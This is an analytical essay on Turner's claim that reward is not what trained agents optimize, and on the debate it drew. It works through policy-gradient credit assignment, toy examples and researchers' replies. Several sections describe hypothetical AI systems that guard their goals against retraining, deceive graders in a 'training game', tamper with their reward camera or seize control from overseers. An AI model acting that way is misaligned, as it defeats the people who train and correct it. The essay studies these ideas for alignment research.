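The main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain. A process called *credit assignment* then identifies which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. The person may have been thinking that it would be fun to see friends, that the shop was close, or that after ordering they should take out their wallet. None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them doesn't produce a desire for reward.

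Turner contrasts this with someone who is thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". In this case, credit assignment does strengthen a thought about reward, and with repetition the person comes to care more about reward for its own sake. He concludes that the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be acting for the sake of reward. But even this person would also have been thinking about the shop and the door, and those thoughts would get some of the credit.

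The example describes a brain, so the argument needs a reason to think that policy gradient methods work similarly. When a reader objected that agents maximize reward by definition, Turner replied with the formula for the simplest such method:

∇J(θ) = average over episodes of [ Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t) × R(τ) ]

J(θ) is the expected reward of a policy with weights θ, a_t is the action the policy took in situation s_t, and R(τ) is the total reward for the whole episode τ. The formula extends Williams's rule from one action to a sequence of them. As Turner said, it contains no instruction for the agent to pursue reward, but it also doesn't single out the decisions that led to the reward. Suppose a policy first either hums or stays silent, then either enters the pizza shop or walks past, with even odds each time, and gets a reward of 1 for entering. If it hums and then enters, the update raises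 the probability of both actions equally. Over many episodes the changes to humming cancel out, because the policy gets as much reward when it is silent. The method therefore assigns credit correctly on average, but any single update can also credit actions that had no effect on the reward.

The formula also applies to actions, not thoughts. It changes every weight that could have made the action more probable, including weights that didn't affect the choice. For example, the red-door agent's first reward raised its weight for doors, which had been 0 and had played no part in the choice.

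In November 2022, Turner corrected the essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, adding a note that this "is not true in general". In the revised text, reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and so "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent.

The correction weakened his case. He had originally written that an agent which doesn't think about reward before receiving it will not become a reward optimizer, because there would be nothing about reward to reinforce. That was close to a proof. The replacement sentence allows that training could connect a network's prediction of reward to its motor commands and so create a new motive, but calls this only one of the directions in which values might form. What had been an impossibility became a conjecture about where updates usually lead. (Turner didn't change every passage.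 Both copies still say that what reward "actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it".)

He supports the conjecture in a footnote, arguing that a network is easier to update in ways that build on concepts it already has. Someone who already runs away from wolves can easily learn to run away from large furry animals after being frightened by a bear. He also cites the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a small change to a network's weights changes its behaviour. The kernel seems to adapt so that a network learns faster along dimensions similar to those it has already learned. It is therefore reasonable to expect early habits to influence later ones, but whether that influence keeps reward out of an agent's motives depends on what the early habits are.

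### The robot and the button

Next, Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In ordinary English a reward is something its recipient wants, so the word suggests that agents want reward before anyone has argued for it. The new name proves nothing about what agents want, but it makes the following story easier to judge.

In the essay's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a trash can. While the robot does this, its network is "probably" processing the trash and the can, so each press strengthens habits such as grabbing whatever looks like trash. Later the robot becomes able to predict that a press triggers an update, and that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want that. He argues that because training has never strengthened any interest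 in updates, the robot won't press the button to get one.

The last step follows if training strengthened only habits about trash, but Turner's "probably" shows that this premise is a guess. The step also relies on the idea he corrected in November, since an update can strengthen a response that the robot wasn't using. And the robot could come to want button presses without caring about updates. If it can see the trainer's thumb move towards the button whenever it is about to do something right, the thumb is like the lamp in the door example, and the robot might learn to do whatever makes the thumb move.

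Turner anticipates a version of this worry. Why wouldn't an early agent think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it", and have that thought strengthened? He answers with a question of his own. If the robot works in a blue room, why wouldn't it think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it"? Both thoughts fit the training, so he sees no reason to single out the one about reward. (He later withdrew this reply for language models, which have read about reward before the training starts.)

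The comparison works for a robot that does one job in one room. In varied training, though, the wall changes colour while reward still accompanies every success. Turner later allows for this, saying that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, every task may strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens only its own habits.

The door agent shows how large the effect could be. Suppose it trains equally often on ten kinds of task, with one weight for the right object in each task and one weight for a lamp that lights up on the right object in every task. Every weight starts at 0. Each rewarded choice adds the same amount to the lamp's weight and to the weight for that task, so the lamp's weight equals the sum of the other ten. Once the agent chooses correctly 95% of the time, the lamp's weight is about 2.7 and each task's weight is about 0.27. If it must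 then choose between a lit crate and the right object unlit, it takes the lit crate 92% of the time. If it had trained on only one task, it would choose at random.

Turner answers that training selects "equally hard" for agents that do the rewarded activities. This is true of their scores, since an agent that ignored the lamp and had a weight of 3 for each task would do just as well in training. But updates that start from 0 don't lead to that agent. The toy model assumes that the network can see a reliable sign of reward and learn about it as easily as about anything else, which may not hold in practice. Even so, varied training gives a reason to single out reward that doesn't apply to blue walls.

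Turner accepts that if the robot hits the button by accident while exploring, before it has any settled interests, credit assignment would make it hit the button again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. So by his own account, ordinary training can produce an agent that presses the button, and avoiding this takes some care from the trainer.

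### Theorems about agents that try everything

Some theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that these theorems can't be a guide to real agents, because they would prove that learning can force anyone to become a drug addict. In value iteration, the table-filling method described earlier, a large reward spreads backward through the table until it influences choices far away. If cocaine gives a reward of 1,000 but is fifty steps away, a discount of 0.9 per step still makes it worth about 5 today. That is more than a single reward of 1 next door, so the agent sets out across the world to take the cocaine.

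People mostly don't do this, because they have never tried the drug and can choose not to. Any AI that tried every action at least once "would quickly kill itself", so designers won't build a general-purpose agent that explores so thoroughly. Turner concludes that the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little—even in spirit".

He is right that the theorems guarantee nothing here, because their conditions aren't met. But value iteration is an awkward example, because it doesn't explore. It works from a complete description of where each action leads and how much reward it brings, which real agents lack. Methods that learn from experience do need to keep trying every action in every situation for the usual theorems to apply.

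The phrase "even in spirit" is too strong, because engineers train many agents in simulators, where a fatal mistake does no harm and the program can start again. Oliver Sourbut commented on the essay that doing "enough" exploration is about half the point of reinforcement learning algorithms. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, thought that trained agents approximately maximize reward in situations that training easily reaches, and that the exceptions are harder to reach. One of his examples was a valid Bitcoin blockchain 20 million blocks long, when the real one had fewer than 750,000. On that view, whether the robot's button is an exception depends on how hard it is to reach in training. An agent can also avoid exploring by predicting the result. Byrnes pointed out that nobody expects an agent to drop an anvil on its head to find out what happens. An agent that can foresee that outcome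 and decline may be able to decline cocaine as well, but a planner that can predict the reward from cocaine without trying it might seek it out.

### What selection for reward selects

Developers keep the agents that earn high reward, which looks like selecting for agents that want reward. Turner first replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce fitness maximizers, so selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that pursue it. This argument is valid even though fitness is a poor analogue of reward, because a single exception disproves a claim about all selection. It doesn't show how often selection does produce such agents. Turner recognizes this limit and calls the selection argument "too weak on its own".

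His second reply, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for its necessary and sufficient conditions. If an agent gets reward in training if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that optimizes reward therefore has no advantage over one that pursues the goal or one that pursues red objects.

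This is also a deduction, but it holds only if the match is exact. Suppose an automatic grader marks 100 tasks and gets 2 of them wrong. An agent that does every task properly scores 98, while one that works out what the grader will accept can score 100. Selection favours the second agent, and as agents become more capable, more of them can find the two errors. Real graders make mistakes, so Turner's argument covers an idealized case. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, based his main objection on imperfect graders.

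### Agents that protect their goals

Turner's third reply to the selection argument is that an intelligent agent would usually avoid being trained into different goals. A robot that wants trash put away can predict that pressing the reward button would gradually make it want to press the button instead of putting trash away, so it leaves the button alone. The same reasoning applies to most goals, since an agent can usually achieve more of a goal by continuing to have it. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. They care about things like dogs and don't want to become people who no longer do.

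This argument explains how a goal could last once an agent has it, but not why the agent would have acquired a goal other than reward. For that, Turner relies on a conjecture that training will make an agent pursue something that accompanied reward before it can make the agent pursue reward itself. He says he holds this kind of model only weakly. The argument also requires that the agent care about the future beyond its next few actions, know how training changes it, and have enough control to stay away from the button. These are nearly the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues listed for deceptive alignment, and an agent could protect a dangerous goal in the same way as a love of clean floors.

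Such an agent would not necessarily leave the button alone. One of the essay's footnotes includes Pope's remark that an AI might take the button to protect its values. The agent's motive is the same in the footnote as in the body of the essay, but the two differ on whether the trainer will still have the button.

Filan wrote out a version of the story that Turner edited and approved. In it, an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever a human approves of what it does. Early training strengthens honest and kind behaviour, and the agent comes to want to be honest and kind more than it wants approval. Once it can see that tricking the human would also earn reward, it avoids anything close to trickery, so training never reinforces trickery.

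Filan doubted it, because training in a complicated environment should also teach an agent to try new things in case they turn out well. He thought people who read a lot about social tricks probably become a bit manipulative even if they like other people. Turner expected agents to learn a narrower habit of trying new things unless doing so would obviously change their values for the worse. He was curious about mathematics and art, for example, but not about a life of crime. He didn't claim to be confident that this would carry over to AI.

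### The evidence from people

Turner treats people as reinforcement learners in the pizza story, the reply about drugs and the account of why people don't wirehead. He says that humans are "probably RL agents in the appropriate ways". But he also says the strongest remaining evidence against his view is that some people care strongly about the signals that update their brains, and many seem to care a little. Matthew Gray, who comments as Vaniver, was more worried than Turner by heroin addicts. People often avoid heroin because others have warned them about it, and Gray didn't think this would scale to a superintelligence. Turner replied that if people vary so much in their susceptibility, a designer who understood the causes could make that susceptibility very small.

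One of Turner's footnotes raises a harder problem. He thinks most people would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. That is almost word for word the choice that defines a reward optimizer in his introduction. He avoids concluding that people are reward optimizers by saying that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal and doubts they are the same. He may well be right, but if he can't say what corresponds to reward in a person, he can't use people as clear evidence that reinforcement learners don't want reward.

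### Exceptions and a request for counter-stories

Turner limits his claim in several ways. He excludes AIXI. He expects intelligent agents to have some "relatively weaker values around reward" alongside their main ones, so an agent that sometimes seeks reward wouldn't refute his claim. He allows that some algorithm may reliably produce reward optimizers. He says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he hasn't tried to analyze. Nearly every AI company now starts from such a model. He also admits that describing weight updates as if they were English sentences may be misleading.

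The September 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, but in the original text Turner said that the key lessons should also apply to agents that plan. The new limit fits some of the arguments poorly, because the robot that declines to press its button does so by predicting what would happen, and people plan too. A network trained with PPO may also learn to plan internally, so the training method doesn't determine whether these arguments apply. Conversely, a system that does no planning can still use its rewards to choose actions. An answer on *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a planner that learns to play a game in which the winning option sometimes switches. Its designers can then replace it with a one-line rule that repeats the last action if recent rewards add up to more than 5 and otherwise does the opposite.

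Turner asked readers for step-by-step stories in which training produces a reward optimizer, and Wei Dai offered one. In his story, the agent receives its reward as an input. A curious agent will notice that the reward varies with its behaviour, and will consider whether trying to increase it would be good or bad. If it concludes "bad", training can adjust it slightly towards "good", because an agent that answers "good" will earn more reward.

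Pope replied that policy gradient methods don't look ahead in this way, so if the agent never tries acting on "good", no update pushes it toward doing so. Gray thought this overlooked networks that already contain some setting for how hard they pursue reward, since updates would then turn that setting up. Turner answered that simpler habits learned earlier would leave little for the updates to improve. If an agent already grabs every lollipop it sees, a desire for reward doesn't help it get more lollipops.

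The door agent example partly supports Turner. When the agent chooses correctly 73% of the time, a rewarded choice changes the weights by 0.27. At 95%, the change is only 0.05, so a lamp that appears late in training gains influence slowly. But this holds only while the old habits keep working. On a harder task where they fail, the updates become large again, and a lamp that is still there gains influence from them.

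### What Turner said he was adding

Turner argues much less for the type claim than for the empirical one. His main evidence is *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. A trainer might reward a robot for moving towards the trash can, even though the trainer doesn't ultimately care how close it gets. This shows that some rewards are only training signals, but a trainer can still choose other rewards to express a goal. Turner says that the type claim shouldn't depend on the choice of algorithm, provided that the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates. That condition excludes AIXI, which uses reward to choose its actions.

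Slides by de Font Reaulx (2026) describe two opposing demands on whatever serves as reward in humans. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal that updates the learner, but also something of basic value that the person tries to achieve. Turner in effect treats reward only as the first, a signal that updates the learner.

The essay's practical advice is to stop looking for reward functions that would be "safe to maximize" and to consider how each stage of training shapes the agent. This advice depends on the empirical claim as well as the type claim. If training did produce agents that maximize their reward function, it would matter a great deal whether that function was safe to maximize, however one classified reward.

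To show that the mistake was widespread, Turner quotes two of the most prominent papers on reinforcement learning. One describes the agent's task as finding the policy that earns the most reinforcement over the long run. The other lists the expected sum of future rewards among the goals that animals might learn to achieve. Filan thought both statements were correct as written. The first describes what researchers want training to accomplish, and he read "rewards" in the second as things an animal values, such as tasty food. Turner took the word to mean a signal in the brain.

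In a footnote, Turner credits Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* with pointing out that a trained agent is "optimized by original reward, but not necessarily optimizing for the original reward". He says his own essay "goes further in several ways" and names two. First, he argues that reward and utility "have different type signatures", a phrase from programming meaning that they are different kinds of object. He says we should think of a reward function as a reinforcement schedule, and not as encoding a goal at all. Second, he expects that trained agents probably won't "try to strongly optimize any reward signal".

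The second addition is more substantial. Mikulik expected the agent's goal to differ from its reward by default, but allowed that it might match. Turner predicts that the number itself will not be a strong motive, which experiments could disprove. The first may only be a change of description, because Mikulik had already called rewards "levers" when discussing how to align an agent directly with its operator. Turner also credits Byrnes with briefly pointing out part of the mistake, and says he had met several alignment researchers who already understood that reward is not the optimization target, "perhaps not in so many words".

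## 2022 to 2025: the argument over whether the essay said anything new

Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, two co-authors of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, replied under Turner's essay. Van Merwijk wrote that the basic conceptual point seemed to him "entirely contained" in their paper, and asked Turner to state briefly what was different if he had missed something. He acknowledged that he and his co-authors might not have communicated everything they had in mind, since he was sometimes surprised that people who had read the paper believed in certain wireheading scenarios.

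Turner answered that only half of his essay was about the improbability of wireheading. The other half argued that reward functions and utility functions are different types of object. He hadn't reread the whole 2019 paper, but he skimmed it and found that it consistently calls reward functions "objectives".

Van Merwijk asked whether it mattered if a reward function was called an "objective function", and compared two descriptions. In both, a reward function affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations the model already performs, and it doesn't encode the model's goal. They differ only in whether the reward function is an objective function. He couldn't see that they implied anything different about how a trained network works.

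He seems to be right. The red-door agent gets the same updates and ends up making the same choices under either description. Both descriptions also share an error, since a reward can raise weights that played no part in the choice. Turner's essay contained the same error until he corrected it that November.

Turner objected to how the word "objective" affects people's thinking. He compared calling reward an objective to calling a blue cake red. Another commenter had imagined a researcher, Bob, who wants his intended behaviour, his reward function and the agent's own goal all to match. Turner replied that Bob's strategy makes no sense because these are different types of thing. Turner also distinguished a reward function, which is a mathematical rule, from the reinforcement events that happen in training. The distinction matters for the red-door agent because the rule covers blue doors but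 no training event involves one. But someone who calls reward an objective can still make this distinction, as Ngo did in 2020 when he wrote that an objective function works only through the samples drawn from it.

### Selection and mechanism

Turner's more substantial complaint was that the 2019 paper, as he remembered from skimming it, was mostly about what training selects for. He asked for examples of anyone reasoning about which computations a reward strengthens when it arrives and "spelling this out in a straightforward fashion".

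Reasoning about selection and reasoning about updates can lead to different predictions. In the example with ten kinds of task and a lamp, an agent that ignores the lamp can score as well as one that follows it, so selection gives no reason to expect one over the other. But if the weights start at 0, the updates produce the agent that prefers the lit crate. So the distinction Turner drew is real, although in this example reasoning about updates makes something like a desire for reward seem more likely.

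Van Merwijk returned to this in a "very late reply", writing that reinforcing earlier computations was "completely core to our story of deception". In that story, a network understands its training and behaves well for its own reasons, and the training process strengthens the network because of that good behaviour. He thought nobody could follow this while picturing reward as a goal that the network receives. He said it was only a metaphor to describe the training process as "trying" to reach an objective and "failing" because the network deceives it.

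The robot in the 3×3 grid shows what van Merwijk meant. It wants to reach corner B but goes to corner A during training, and the updates don't change its goal. He is right that this is easy to understand in terms of updates, but he was wrong that it makes no sense otherwise. One can also explain it in terms of selection, since a deceptive robot and an honest one get the same score and selection by score can't distinguish them. The paper's remark that an update after misbehaviour might improve a system's planning without changing its goal supports him better. That remark is about what a particular update does to a particular network, so Turner's memory of the paper was a little unfair.

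Turner accepted that the authors "had good implicit models" of the point, but doubted that he would have written the paper that way if he had fully absorbed the lesson. Van Merwijk objected to the word "implicit". He said that he and his co-authors had understood the point explicitly and that it had informed all their thinking, though he didn't claim that they had communicated it well.

Turner then described the experience behind his essay. When he explained how reward shapes a network, some people told him that this was obvious or that they had thought of it themselves. Some of them then kept making what he considered the mistake. He had also not found earlier statements of the point. He said he would change his mind if he saw several comments that clearly explained it, posted before his essay by people he hadn't influenced.

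Readers produced some of that evidence in comments on the essay. One posted the passage in which Drexler had called rewards "signals that guide training". Ngo quoted his own 2020 essay, where he wrote that samples drawn from the objective function "shape that agent's motivations and cognition". Turner agreed with Ngo's passage and so conceded that Ngo had made the point, but he suspected the passage was too mild to correct the enormous mistakes he saw in alignment thinking.

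Turner's correction of November 2022 also weakens the priority claim, because he withdrew the account he had failed to find in other people's writing. His replacement describes what Williams's 1992 rule does, which anyone who has implemented REINFORCE knows. The essay's remaining contribution was the advice to think about alignment in those terms, which few people had given so directly.

Van Merwijk had his own explanation for Turner's experience. One person explains an idea. A second person doesn't get it from the explanation, works it out, writes a new explanation, and concludes that the old one never contained the insight. A third person then does the same to the second. Van Merwijk thought Turner was probably the second person. If some people who had heard Turner's explanation also kept making the mistake, then the fact that readers of the 2019 paper still made it doesn't show that the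 paper lacked the idea.

Van Merwijk added that he had been correcting people himself, mostly outside LessWrong, by telling them not to expect wireheading from reinforcement learning agents in general unless the training environment included that option. This is close to the empirical claim, and it is more specific about reward than anything he and his co-authors published in 2019. If he was saying this before July 2022, Turner wasn't the first to hold the view, but Turner was the one who argued for it publicly at length.

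### Who already knew

Hubinger wrote that the 2019 paper is "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes for a specified reward function, and that the research community had engaged heavily with the idea since. He agreed that many alignment researchers used to make the mistake, but said that most serious ones now understood the distinction. He liked the essay and was glad Turner had written it, because different explanations work for different people. He objected only to Turner's suggestion that most alignment researchers didn't already know this.

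People had already heard of the idea. In February 2021 Daniel Filan interviewed Hubinger for AXRP about how a learned model's goals could differ from the goals people used to select it. Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), published on Astral Codex Ten three months before Turner's essay, opens with a meme that Yudkowsky had retweeted. But Alexander said he wanted to popularize "obscure and hard-to-understand" parts of AI alignment, so he, at least, didn't think his readers already understood the idea.

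Turner replied to Hubinger with incidents from private conversations. He had asked a senior researcher what would result from a specific training scenario, and the researcher made the mistake, then acknowledged it. Another respected researcher seemed to make the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with him. Turner also wasn't sure whether he and Paul Christiano agreed. He said these experiences mattered more to him than "Who said what in past posts?", because he was still explaining the point every week, whoever had said it first. That worried him more than who got credit. Nobody else can check these incidents, and they may not be representative, because someone who often explains a point will tend to meet people who need it explained.

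Hubinger and Turner also disagreed about whether reward functions should be called objectives. Hubinger said that people often structure them that way, and that with something like AIXI one could usually build a reward maximizer directly. Turner answered that AIXI and other planning agents with hard-coded goals were the known exceptions, and that nobody would reach artificial general intelligence through them. But Hubinger's argument doesn't require anyone to build AIXI. If a reward function would fully determine what an ideal planner pursues, it is enough to specify a goal, whether or not training gives a network that goal. Turner's claim that training usually doesn't do so is compatible with this.

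Hubinger also mentioned his own essay *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* as a precedent. It proposes that developers write down a "training story", an account of what kind of system they expect their training to produce and why. Turner said this sounded good to him and agreed that the idea wasn't original to his essay. Training stories cover much of Turner's practical advice to think about what each stage of training builds.

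Turner later reread Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward*, which he had credited in a footnote. He said he was "pleasantly surprised" by its treatment of the subject and its hedges, and now thought it more likely that at least some people had understood these points. He added that he had become more pessimistic for other reasons. This is his clearest concession on priority, and the texts support it, since the definitional claim appears in Mikulik's essay in almost the same words.

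### Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo agreed with the point but thought Turner had stated it "far too strongly". The essay reminded him of a change of mind he had tried to convey in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, and he said he had once made the mistake himself. He objected to Turner's warning that any reasoning from the premise of reward optimization is now suspect, because it assumes that people had been using the premise in the mistaken way. He suggested first looking for readings of their claims that were consistent with Turner's insight. He also asked whether the essay led to any specific disagreement with a threat model that Ajeya Cotra had published the same month.

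Turner considered going through Cotra's text for disagreements, but decided that people would get defensive if he told them how they had been reasoning wrongly. He instead offered a new way of thinking and left them to apply it. This made it hard to test his claim that other researchers had reasoned wrongly, because the essay quotes reinforcement learning papers but no text on AI risk that contains the mistake.

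Turner reported only one test of whether reinforcement learning professionals already understood the point. He argued that if they did, some of them would have objected to *Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper in which David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues hypothesized that maximizing reward is enough to produce most of the abilities people associate with intelligence. He searched for 15 minutes and found no such objection. Ngo quoted the paper's summary and asked which claim Turner disagreed with, since reward can drive intelligent behaviour whether or not the trained agent aims at it. Ngo added that biologists who describe evolution as optimizing for genetic fitness aren't making a mistake about what people want. Turner checked again, found that he had misread part of the paper, and provisionally retracted his comment, though he still thought that Sutton and his colleagues didn't understand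 the key points.

Ngo recommended distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's, and avoiding the phrase "the RL agent's optimization target", which could mean either. He disliked Turner's title because it suggests there is only one target. He predicted that reinforcement learning researchers who adopted these terms would mostly give sensible answers. Turner thought Ngo might count researchers as understanding the point if they admitted it when pressed, whereas Turner also required them to stop making statements that contradict it.

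A critic later cited an earlier blog post's claim that systems trained by reinforcement learning optimize only the features in the reward function and are indifferent to anything the designers left out. The post's author replied that the sentence wasn't literally true but was a reasonable shorthand for the truth, and that they had probably understood Turner's point when they wrote it. The author passes Ngo's test for understanding, but under Turner's test the sentence is an instance of the mistake. The red-door agent is a counterexample because it cares mostly about redness, which isn't part of its reward function. The shorthand works better for agents whose training covers the situations in question, such as one that has often had to choose between blue doors and red crates.

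Ngo and Turner also disagreed about whether better reward functions would help. Turner had written that in his way of thinking there is "only an inner alignment problem", the problem of growing good cognition inside the agent. The essay now says "only one question" instead. Ngo called this an overcorrection, because rewards are one of the few tools a designer has for shaping an agent's thinking, and an agent rewarded for lying will probably become less honest. Turner agreed that people shouldn't reward obviously bad behaviour. He doubted the more ambitious proposal, called *amplification*, in which AI assistance makes the reward signal better at separating good behaviour from bad, because he didn't know how a given pattern of reward produces a given kind of thinking. Ngo replied that amplification could simply help to catch more lies. On that reading the disagreement is small, and the robot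 trainer in Turner's example, who presses the button only when trash goes into the can, is also choosing rewards with care.

Ngo also objected to Turner's statement that reward does not "magically spawn" thoughts about reward and reinforce them. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent policy will have the concept of reward anyway, because it will know a good deal about machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed, explained that he had meant only that reward does not do both, and changed "magically" to "automatically". Ngo then argued that if such an agent pursues reward as a means to other things, it is more plausible that it will come to want reward for itself, unless the two kinds of wanting arise very differently. He said the line between them isn't clear in people. This is a good objection to the empirical claim, and it doesn't depend on anyone misunderstanding reinforcement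 learning.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had given feedback on the 2019 paper before its publication, took a position between Turner and his critics. He also found himself explaining the point a lot. He thought the people he explained it to understood it but mostly hadn't applied it to some parts of their other reasoning about alignment. He was less convinced that calling reward a base objective is wrong, though he thought he might agree once he understood what Turner meant.

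Shah's comment is better evidence than Turner's list of incidents, because Shah had no stake in whether the essay was new. Van Merwijk's remark that he had been correcting people for some time supports the same conclusion. Hubinger may still be right that most serious researchers would have answered a direct question correctly. Shah's description is consistent with that, and on his account the dispute is about what people assumed when nobody asked them.

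In May 2023, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* agreed that Turner's claims were "true and important" but preferred the narrower claim that running a policy trained with current methods doesn't necessarily give a system that acts to maximize the reward function. This is the definitional claim, which leaves little to argue about, and the post itself found it more obvious and less interesting. It added that researchers do pursue the goal of building a system that maximizes a reward function. Filan had made a similar observation under Turner's essay, that if a training algorithm failed to produce agents that get reward, the field would look for another algorithm. Such researchers will make sure that agents earn more reward, but they may be satisfied with an agent that does so without wanting reward.

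### What Yudkowsky, Cotra, Cohen and Bengio wrote

Turner's claim about the field is easier to judge from what people wrote than from what they told him. Yudkowsky, Cotra, Michael Cohen and Yoshua Bengio all wrote about advanced AI and reward within three years of the essay, and they didn't all treat reward maximization the same way.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, from June 2022, is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In one item he makes the definitional claim outright, writing that training hard on an exact loss function (the score that training is meant to reduce) doesn't give the AI an internal copy of that function to keep pursuing in new situations. His example is again that people don't pursue genetic fitness. A little later he discusses an AI that strongly optimizes a reward signal, and warns that it could raise the signal by deceiving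 or replacing the people who produce it. He presents this as what would happen even if training succeeded in making the AI want the signal, which he has just said nobody knows how to do, so he neither assumes nor argues that trained systems will want reward. He still speaks of loss functions as things that a system could be aligned with, so he doesn't make the type claim.

Ngo asked about Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, which describes an imagined model, Alex, that a company trains on many kinds of task with rewards based on human judgments. Alex comes to understand the world well, including the people who judge its work. Because those people make mistakes, misleading them sometimes earns more reward than being honest. Training therefore pushes Alex towards doing whatever will get a high score, which Cotra calls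 *playing the training game*. An agent gains the same advantage by working out which 2 of 100 tasks the grader marks wrongly.

Cotra argues for this conclusion rather than assuming it. Her argument is about how Alex behaves during training, and she leaves open what Alex ultimately wants. She argues that Alex would have reason to seize control once it could, whether it was motivated by reward or had other goals. So her threat model still holds if the definitional claim is true, and most of it holds even if the empirical claim is true. Turner can still object that she reasons about what training selects for and doesn't trace how the motive would form. Shah disagreed "somewhat" with her text, for reasons similar to Turner's.

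The strongest support for Turner comes from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is true by putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it between the box and the camera.

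A planning agent can have reason to run the test even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is very unlikely. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, the box shows 0.6, and running the test means losing one step's reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, the piece of paper raises the reward from 0.6 to 1 on each of the remaining 999 steps, a gain of about 400. The agent therefore expects to gain from the test if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%. Once the test succeeds, the agent has reason to keep the paper in place and to stop anyone from removing it, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent could be very dangerous to people who try.

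They state their assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, must rationally weigh what it would gain and lose by learning, and must have no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis. It must sacrifice little by running the test, and it must be able to find a way to intervene and to win any contest over it. They don't list an assumption that training will make the agent want reward, because their agent plans to get reward from the start. They argue about which thing in the world such an agent would count as its reward. Turner's objection fits this paper well, because AIXI-like planners plan for reward by construction, but a network trained with REINFORCE might never run the calculation above. To apply the result to such a network, somebody would have to show both that it plans and that it plans for reward.

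Turner linked that paper to Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In a retrospective on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he reported that Bengio had recently presented slides at an alignment workshop on the view that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers. When Turner questioned this, Bengio was "incredulous" that he disagreed. The next slide cited Cohen and his co-authors. Turner sent Bengio the essay, and Bengio disagreed with it. Turner found this worrying because of Bengio's influence on AI policy.

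Another commenter suspected that Bengio had been talking about what training searches for, while Turner was talking about what the trained policy aims at. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant trained policies and had said they would, by default, maximize reward outside the situations they trained in. Turner added that Bengio later seemed to back down, but in a way that didn't fit his slides. This is Turner's recollection of a conversation, so it needs to be compared with what Bengio published.

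Bengio's essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) treats wireheading as a danger of training AI to maximize reward, since a system may get more reward by taking over its source than by doing what people intended. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and three co-authors conclude that an advanced system with the objective of maximizing its reward would have a strong incentive to keep people from withholding it. Both texts largely assume that the trained system adopts this objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with Cohen and others, also covers goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one elsewhere. Bengio thus accepts the definitional claim there, while still worrying about agents that seize their rewards. His published work supports much of Turner's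 report, and it also matches Shah's description of people who know the point but don't always use it.

The premise Turner attacked is therefore much more visible in the work of Cohen, Hutter and Bengio than in that of Yudkowsky and Cotra. Yudkowsky and Cotra wrote mainly for the forums where Hubinger's paper was well known, while Cohen and Hutter came from the theory of ideal reinforcement learners. This difference fits Hubinger's claim about alignment researchers better than Turner's, if "alignment researchers" means the people who read those forums. Turner's claim is better supported for reinforcement learning theory, though six texts are a small sample.

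### The 2022 Review

In December 2023, LessWrong's users began their annual review of posts, covering those from 2022. Olli Järviniemi, an alignment researcher, wrote the most detailed assessment of Turner's essay. He had first learned about inner alignment from *Risks from Learned Optimization* and popular accounts of it. He could "parrot back" terms like "mesa-optimizer", but the idea didn't click until he read Turner's essay some months later. He liked that Turner didn't need the paper's four terms for the two optimizers and their two objectives, and that Turner stripped the word "reward" of its pleasant associations. Järviniemi also said he had made the mistake Turner describes, though some people might doubt that anyone does.

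He agreed with Turner that some people assume reward is the optimization target by definition or by design, when this is a claim that needs an argument. He was sympathetic to the objection that Turner had gone a bit too far, and to arguments that reward maximization deserves special attention as a hypothesis. He also complained that "maximizing reward" isn't well defined, since it could mean maximizing any of several things, as in the example of the box and the camera. He ranked the essay among the best of the year.

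Järviniemi's history is good evidence on whether the essay was new, because he had read the 2019 paper and still learned something from the essay. He learned the definitional claim, which the 2019 paper contains. Another reader wrote that the essay had made them understand something important and reconsider several related beliefs. These accounts support Hubinger's remark that different explanations click for different people, and Turner deserves credit for teaching the idea to readers who had not learned it from the 2019 paper.

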